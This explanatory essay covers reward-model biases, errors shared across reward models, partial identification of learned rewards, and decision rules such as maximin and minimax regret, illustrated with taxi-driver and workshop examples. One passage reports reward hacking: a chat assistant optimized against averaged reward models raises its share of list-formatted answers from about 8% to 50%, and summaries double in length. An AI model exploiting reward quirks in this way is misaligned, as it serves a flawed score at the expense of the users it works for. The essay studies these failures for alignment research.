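Length bias also appears to follow the data. Fein and colleagues found that an older OpenAssistant model favored longer answers to math problems, while several newer models, whose developers had selected data to prevent this, favored shorter ones. The newer models sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. However, they also have different base models from the older one, so this comparison isolates the effect of the data less well than retraining the same base model would.

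Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, change the loss. They keep the usual preference term and add a penalty that grows with how well a second network can predict an unwanted attribute from the reward model's internal features. They report that this reduces biases toward length, formatting and agreement with the user, and that language models trained with the resulting rewards do better on several benchmarks. They attribute the original biases to the preference data, so they offer the new loss as a way to reduce those biases, not to identify their source.

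Fein and colleagues instead tried to remove biases after training. They averaged a reward model's internal features over long answers and over short ones, took the difference as a "length direction", and subtracted each answer's component in that direction. If the component is 2.0 for a long answer and 0.5 for a short one, and the model weights it by −0.4 in the score, the long answer loses 0.6 relative to the short one. Subtracting the component removes that difference.

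The correction worked reasonably well for length and for biases against answers that express uncertainty and toward answers in certain positions in a list. Correcting all three reduced average accuracy on a standard benchmark only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The correction did not work for agreement with the user, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused other problems.

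Successfully removing a bias from a reward model shows how the model stores the bias, but not where it came from. For example, the base model can supply a feature that tracks length, while the preference data determine whether that feature raises or lowers the score. To find the source, the developer still has to retrain the reward model with a different base model or different data.

### When reward models agree on the same mistake

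Reward models with different base models can agree because they share an error, so their agreement isn't enough to show that a result comes from the data, or that it is right. If five models each misjudge 20% of answers, independently of each other, a majority will be wrong on about 6%. If they all misjudge the same answers, the majority will be wrong on 20%, and comparing the models won't reveal the errors.

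Eisenstein and colleagues observed both effects when they averaged the scores of five reward models. They used the scores to pick the best of 64 summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the picks with ordinary summaries. The picks won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five trained from the same pretrained copy, and 90.0% with five trained from different pretrained copies. Greater variety in pretraining therefore canceled out some errors.

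Other errors remained after averaging. When the researchers trained a chat assistant to maximize the average score, the share of its answers containing lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data had them. Training against a single reward model had much the same result for three of the five. In a similar experiment, summaries became twice as long. All the reward models had learned from the same comparisons with the same loss, and their pretraining text came from the same collection, so changing the seed could not remove an error caused by any of these.

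A completely separate model can make the same kind of error. In the study by Revel and colleagues, the second reward model disagreed with the human label on 26% of the comparisons in its own training data. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, also judged the answers. It agreed with the human label in 86% of the cases where both reward models had agreed with the label, but in only 34% of the cases where both had disagreed with it. The human labels may be mistaken in those cases, or GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models may share a bias from similar pretraining text. New raters could help settle which explanation is right by judging the disputed answers carefully.

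Comparing reward models with people can also expose errors that the models share. The 2025 study by Christian and colleagues used a website where volunteers choose which of two items, such as things, people or ideas, they rank higher. If we ignore ties, a typical pair of reward models put two items in the same order about 78% of the time, but a reward model and the volunteers agreed only about 65% of the time. The volunteers ranked "Universe" first out of more than 7,000 items, while the reward models ranked it around 320th on average. These volunteers don't represent the public, and they saw pictures that the reward models did not, so not every difference is an error by the models.

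### From word scores to behavior after training

People rarely ask for one-word answers, and a reward model affects them only through the language model that a developer trains with it. That training usually penalizes moving away from the language model's original behavior, so the result depends on that behavior as well as on the reward.

Suppose a reward model scores "love" 0.5 higher than "freedom", and the developer trains two language models that choose only between these words. With a penalty of standard strength, training multiplies each model's odds of choosing "love" by exp(0.5), or about 1.65.

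| Probability of "love" before training | After training |
|---|---|
| 60% | 71% |
| 40% | 52% |

If the language model and the reward model start from the same base model, the base model's preference counts twice. Christian and colleagues point out that the penalty preserves the preference already in the language model's starting probabilities, and the reward adds it again.

Some evidence suggests their results extend beyond single words. In 2025, the researchers used an optimization method to search for longer high-scoring answers and found similar patterns. But many of those answers were ungrammatical strings that a language model would be very unlikely to produce, so their scores may have little effect on its behavior.

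Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models give higher or lower scores to answers typical of a particular language model. For 4,800 ordinary answers to questions from real users, they measured how likely each of ten language models was to write the answer, compared with the other nine, and correlated this with the reward models' scores. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but every reward model had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.4 with at least one language model. The researchers suspect that preference datasets contain many answers from these model families. If so, the data could produce this bias without any contribution from the base model.

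A more direct test would be to train one language model against several reward models that differ only in their base model, then compare the results on realistic questions. The closest evidence so far concerns language models rather than reward models. Christian and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Sonia Murthy and colleagues tracked how language models' trade-offs between competing values changed during preference training. The differences between base models were largest at the start and narrowed during training, but did not disappear.

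## Deciding, collecting data and reporting when a range remains

An audit may leave several rewards that fit the data equally well but have different best actions. Three common rules for choosing an action anyway are to pick the one that does best on average across those rewards, the one with the best worst case, or the one with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best action under the same reward.

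### Three rules that can disagree

Suppose a company owns 30 workshops like the one described earlier. Each makes 1 unit and sells it for 2, for a profit of 1. Each could instead take an order that pays 12 in total for 3 units. The company accepts the earlier estimate that 3 units will cost between 7 and 13 to make. The cost is the same in every workshop.

| Cost of 3 units | Profit from the order | Profit from 1 unit | Regret if it takes the order | Regret if it makes 1 unit |
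|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 13 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If the company treats the three costs as equally likely, the order earns 2.33 on average and all 30 workshops should take it. Under maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case, no workshop should take it, because the worst payoff is −1 from taking the order and 1 from declining it. Under minimax regret, a company with a single workshop would take the order, because the largest regret is 2 from taking it and 4 from declining it. A company with 30 workshops can lower its largest regret by splitting them. If 20 take the order, the regret per workshop is at most 1.33, which it reaches at a cost of 7 or 13. Manski recommends this kind of diversification because it limits the damage from either mistake. The 20 workshops would also reveal the true cost before the next order.

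Sometimes no rule is necessary. If the order paid 15, it would be more profitable at all three costs. Decision theorists agree that people should reject an action that is never better than another and sometimes worse.

Averaging requires assuming probabilities that the owner's past choices can't confirm. The company doesn't need exact probabilities, though, because the order is better whenever the expected cost is below 11. The other two rules need no probabilities but depend heavily on the ends of the range. If the cost could be as high as 15, the largest regret from taking the order would rise to 4, and a company with one workshop would have no reason to prefer the order.

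Minimax regret is also awkward because adding an option that ranks worst can reverse the choice between the others. Suppose the company could sign a contract that loses 5 if the cost is 7 or 9 and pays 6 if it is 13. The largest regrets are then 7 for the order, 5 for making 1 unit and 10 for the contract. The contract ranks worst, but adding it changes the choice from the order to making 1 unit.

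Profits have a natural zero and scale, but learned rewards often don't. Adding 5 to both profits in the last row would change the maximin choice to the order, without changing the regrets or the difference between the averages. Maximin is therefore risky when the data leave an added constant undetermined, as they usually do. Multiplying both profits in that row by 4 would change the choice under averaging and minimax regret to 1 unit. Anyone who applies those two rules to rewards of undetermined scale has to choose a common scale and should report it as an assumption.

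With limited data, chance can also lead the company to a wrong choice. Regret is then the probability of a wrong choice multiplied by the resulting loss. A dataset that leads to a wrong choice 30% of the time, with a loss of 1, has a regret of 0.3, while one that does so 5% of the time, with a loss of 10, has a regret of 0.5. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, recommends judging how informative a medical trial is by its maximum regret, and developers could compare preference datasets in the same way.

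The calculations are harder when sampling error and partial identification occur together. Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, solve a simplified case completely, but they say that applying the theory to a real policy takes some "leaps of faith". The review *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes Kohei Yata's exact minimax-regret rules for a more general class of problems.

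### The most robust answer for a given use

Most methods for learning rewards pick one reward that fits the data and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead define a loss, based on the intended use, for each possible output under each reward that fits. They then choose the output whose largest loss is smallest. If the output is a policy for a new environment, the loss is regret, so this is the minimax-regret rule. If the output is a number and the loss is the size of the error, the chosen output is the midpoint of the range.

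In their example, a simulated person called Alice values three kinds of object on a road, and the learner has to estimate how much better she likes one driving policy than another. It has six pieces of feedback, some demonstrations and some comparisons. Under the rewards that fit this feedback, the difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. The method returns 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82, while picking any one of those rewards arbitrarily has a worst-case error of 1.64. The true difference is 0.39.

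The worst-case error is at least as useful as the estimate. Since the range includes zero, the six pieces of feedback don't determine which policy Alice prefers, and reporting only 0.2 would hide this. The sufficiency test of Skalse and colleagues would also detect the ambiguity, but it would give the same result if the range were 0.38 to 0.40, where the ambiguity is harmless. Lazzati and Metelli's measure distinguishes the two cases.

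The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the set. Their algorithm assumes that Alice's comparisons contain no errors, that her demonstrations are within a stated amount of optimal, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. One mistaken comparison could exclude the true reward. The algorithm also covers only comparisons between two policies, and they leave other uses to future work.

When the desired output is itself a reward, the one with the smallest worst-case error may not fit the data. If the data leave only 2 and 10 as possible values of some reward, reporting 6 limits the error to 4, although 6 is certainly wrong. Reporting 6 is therefore reasonable as an estimate meant to limit error, but misleading as a description of what someone wants.

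### Averaging the rewards that fit

Guarding against the worst reward can be too cautious, and the policy that does so is often hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, average over the set of rewards instead. They prove that the policy with the best average performance is also the best policy under the average reward. In the workshop example, the average of the three costs is 9.67, which gives a profit of 12 − 9.67 = 2.33, the same as the average of the three profits.

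Averaging over infinitely many rewards requires weights. Lazzati and Metelli prove that even treating every reward between −1 and 1 as equally likely for each action in each state can favor some policies over others. For example, suppose a very patient taxi driver can stay at the station or the airport, or switch between them. Under these weights, the best plan has a 35% chance of being to settle at the station, a 35% chance of being to settle at the airport, and a 29% chance of being to shuttle back and forth. Shuttling is less likely to be best because it earns the average of two rewards, which is less often extreme than a single reward. Staying wherever the driver starts has a close to zero chance of being best.

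They choose weights that make every policy equally likely in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Under these weights, for softmax behavior, each state's value V is equally likely to be anywhere between −C and C, for some constant C. The average of V is then zero, so the average reward for each action is the logarithm of its observed choice probability. For a demonstrator who always acts optimally, the average reward is equivalent to 1 for each demonstrated action and 0 for the alternatives. An analyst can estimate either average reward from demonstrations alone.

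The first of these is the plain reward from the taxi example, which predicted that road works would have no effect on the driver's choices. Averaging therefore produces a reward that analysts often choose for convenience. In Lazzati and Metelli's simulations, the new environment reversed the direction of each movement action, but the agent still tended to repeat the demonstrated actions. Lazzati and Metelli say that the weights are a mathematical tool and not a belief about the demonstrator, and an audit should describe the result in the same way.

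### Data that shrink the range

More observations of the same behavior can't separate rewards that all predict it, so useful new data come from situations where the remaining rewards' predictions differ. During the road works, when half of all attempts to switch fail, the predicted probability of staying at the airport is 0.50 under the plain reward and 0.26 under the deposit reward. Observing 70 airport decisions in that period would give a sampling margin of about 12 points, half the difference between the two predictions.

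Cao and colleagues prove that softmax behavior under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, or under two discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant if the reward is the same in both cases. The taxi example has four unknowns, the values of the station and the airport in each of the two environments. The reward for each of the four combinations of place and action must match across the environments, which gives four equations. These determine everything except one added constant.

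In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Paul Rolland and colleagues turn this into a condition that analysts can check before collecting any behavior. They put the coefficients of the equations into a matrix and prove that the reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the matrix's rank is one less than twice the number of states. For the taxi driver, the required rank is 3, and the road works satisfy the condition.

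The extra data can also contradict the model. In this example, the log odds of staying at the station and at the airport must add up to 1.39 both before and during the road works. Probabilities of 0.92 and 0.26 satisfy this. If the probabilities were instead 0.92 and 0.50, no reward of the assumed form would fit, and the analyst would have to question the discount factor, the softmax rule or the assumption that rewards depend only on the attempted action.

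A small change in the environment may satisfy the condition and still be useless in practice. If only 1% of switches failed, the two rewards' predictions at the airport would differ by about 0.3 percentage points, and detecting that difference would take roughly 100,000 decisions. Rolland and colleagues also warn that small errors in estimated transition probabilities can change the rank, so two environments may appear more informative than they are.

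Some ambiguity remains in every environment. If rain makes each hour worth 5 less to the driver whatever they do, their choices between the station and the airport won't reveal it, because the driver can't affect the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that when part of the state evolves independently of everything else, including the person's actions, no number of demonstrators can determine the full reward. They also show that a reward learned from demonstrators may still be good enough for choosing a policy in a new environment.

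An analyst who can choose the environments may not need many. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that if a learner can use any environment, the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies the more realistic case where the list of environments is fixed and demonstrations are hard to collect. Its method first tries each environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one expected to add the most information about parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

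In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first stage needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as 100 spread evenly across the mazes. It often chose mazes in which nobody could reach a goal. The demonstrator wandered at random there, which showed that all the reachable cells had the same reward. In another test, the researchers used 100 demonstrations from a varied set of environments and measured the largest loss across 1,000 new ones:

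| How the researchers chose the environments | Largest loss |
|---|---|
| Most informative each time | 0.13 |
| Each in turn | 0.20 |
| One environment throughout | 0.24 |

Choosing environments carefully gave no advantage when they all revealed the same parts of the reward. When no environment revealed a particular part, collecting more demonstrations did not remove the resulting error. The demonstrators were simulated, and the method was given the relevant features and the amount of noise in their choices, so human demonstrations would be a harder test.

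Knowing the reward for part of a task can also shrink the set. In Lazzati and Metelli's framework, each known fact is one more constraint on the reward. Suppose fare records show that staying an hour is worth the same to the taxi driver at the station and the airport. Then only one reward fits the choices, apart from an added constant. It predicts that the driver will spend 18% of hours at the airport during the road works, which is between the deposit reward's 10% and the plain reward's 29%.

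The value of a new dataset depends on what the analyst already has. In an example from Manski, data from three clinicians separately place patients' chance of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the true chance is the same for all three, it must be between 50% and 60%. The second and third ranges are enough to show this, so the first adds nothing even though it is the narrowest.

### Comparisons when raters disagree

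Preference datasets have a similar problem if raters have different tastes and the developer doesn't know who made which comparison. Suppose half of the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Each answer then beats each of the others 50% of the time, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. More pairwise comparisons can't distinguish the two cases, but asking each rater to rank all three answers can, because B is always in the middle in the first case but not in the second. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that pairwise comparisons are not enough to recover the preferences of such groups, and that developers need rankings of three or more answers.

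Anonymous preferences can't determine even the average reward across raters, as *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves. Suppose 60% of comparisons favor A over B. If all raters are alike, the Bradley–Terry gap is 0.41 in favor of A. But if two-thirds of the raters pick A 89.5% of the time and the rest pick it 1% of the time, the overall rate is still 60%, while the average gap is 0.10 in favor of B, because the minority feels more strongly. Recording which rater made each choice would reveal the two groups here, provided that each rater made enough choices.

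Forced choices are also ambiguous, because an even split between two answers could mean that half of the raters strongly prefer each one or that none of them care and all pick at random. A developer might offer users both answers in the first case and use the cheaper one in the second. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that no estimator can distinguish lasting disagreement from hidden ties using anonymous forced choices alone. Letting raters decline to choose would supply some of the missing information.

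### A one-page report

A short report can show a user what remains uncertain and why. It should state the target quantity, the range under each assumption, the breakdown point, and which assumptions the analyst made for convenience. Here is an example for the taxi driver's reward.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Share of hours the driver will spend at the airport during the road works |
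| Decision | Whether to build a waiting area, which is worthwhile if the share is at least 20% |
| Data | Under normal conditions, the driver stays at the station 80% of the time and at the airport 50% of the time |
| Assumptions behind every range | Softmax choices; discount factor of 0.9; rewards that depend on the place and the attempted action; a driver who knows how often switches fail |
| Breakdown point | The share reaches 20% only if an hour of staying is worth at least 0.13 less at the airport than at the station |
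| Made for convenience | The softmax rule, the discount factor, and the last two rows of the table below |
| Most useful new data | Choices during the first days of the road works; fare records |

The second table gives the ranges. The first four assumptions run from weakest to strongest, and the last two are alternatives to the fourth.

| Assumption | Predicted share |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0–100% |
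| An hour of staying differs in value by at most 1 between the two places | 6–46% |
| It differs by at most 0.5 | 10–29% |
| It is worth the same in both places | 18% |
| The reward has one weight for the airport and one for switching | 31% |
| Every state has a value of zero (the plain reward) | 29% |

The last three assumptions all fit the driver's choices perfectly. The two convenient ones support building the waiting area, but the one that fare records could check does not. A user who received only the two-weight reward would see a prediction of 31%, well above the 20% threshold, and would have no reason to look for the fare records.

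The breakdown point makes the disagreement easier to investigate. The two-weight reward implies that an hour of staying is worth 0.55 less at the airport. If the true difference is smaller than 0.13, or if staying is worth more at the airport, the case for building fails. City staff may know something about this difference even if they don't know the technical details of the model.

The ranges all depend on a shared set of assumptions. For example, the 10–29% range no longer holds if the driver's reward also depends on whether a switch succeeds. A longer report could relax that assumption too, or vary the discount factor. A one-page report need only name the assumptions that the analyst did not vary.

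### Whether ranges prevent decisions

All generalization needs assumptions, so some may object that it is unfair to criticize a learned reward for having them. Manski notes that without assumptions, data on the outcomes of one treatment do not restrict what the average outcome would be if everyone received it, unless outcomes have known limits. The report on the taxi driver keeps several assumptions throughout. It is meant to show a user which of them the prediction depends on and whether there is any evidence for those.

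Another objection is that wide ranges keep people from making decisions. This concern has influenced statisticians before. According to Manski, William Cochran and two colleagues suggested in 1954 that surveys report the largest error that missing answers could cause. Cochran later played down the idea because the resulting figures were too large to be useful.

As a test, suppose the waiting area's net benefit is proportional to the airport share minus 20%, so it is a net loss when the share is below 20%.

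| Predicted share | Largest regret from building | Largest regret from not building | Minimax-regret choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100% | 20 | 80 | Build |
| 6–46% | 14 | 26 | Build |
| 10–29% | 9.6 | 9.4 | Don't build, by a narrow margin |
| 18% | 2 | 0 | Don't build |

The planner can make a choice in every row, even the one with a range of 0–100%. In that row, the choice depends only on the payoffs, not on the driver. In the third row, the two options are so close that a few days of observation would probably help more than further argument about the rule.

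A planner can therefore still make a decision with a range, but the range alone doesn't determine which one. A planner who used maximin would not build in any of the four rows, because not building can't lose anything. Manski accepts that when no option is best under every possibility, a planner can defend a choice as reasonable but not as optimal. Choosing between the rules is partly a question of values, which the planner would have to answer openly. With a single prediction of 31%, the planner would not have faced that question, but only because the prediction left out the possibilities that raise it.

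A range can also be informative without identifying the best action. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask which decisions an AI system might make in a new environment, given its past behavior and the results. They assume that the system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the original environment. In one example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, and a new drug then gives every patient a blood pressure that only 40% of patients had before. The system might expect the difference between the treatments' success rates to be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so it could choose either treatment.

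If 90% of the original patients had already had that blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the lower end of the range would be 0.35. The user would still not know how strongly the system favored the first treatment, but could be sure that it would not choose the second, and many safety questions only require ruling out the harmful action.

None of these methods protects against a possibility that nobody has listed. Manski says that decision theory deals only with known unknowns. For example, every row of the report is wrong if the taxi driver plans to retire when the road works begin.
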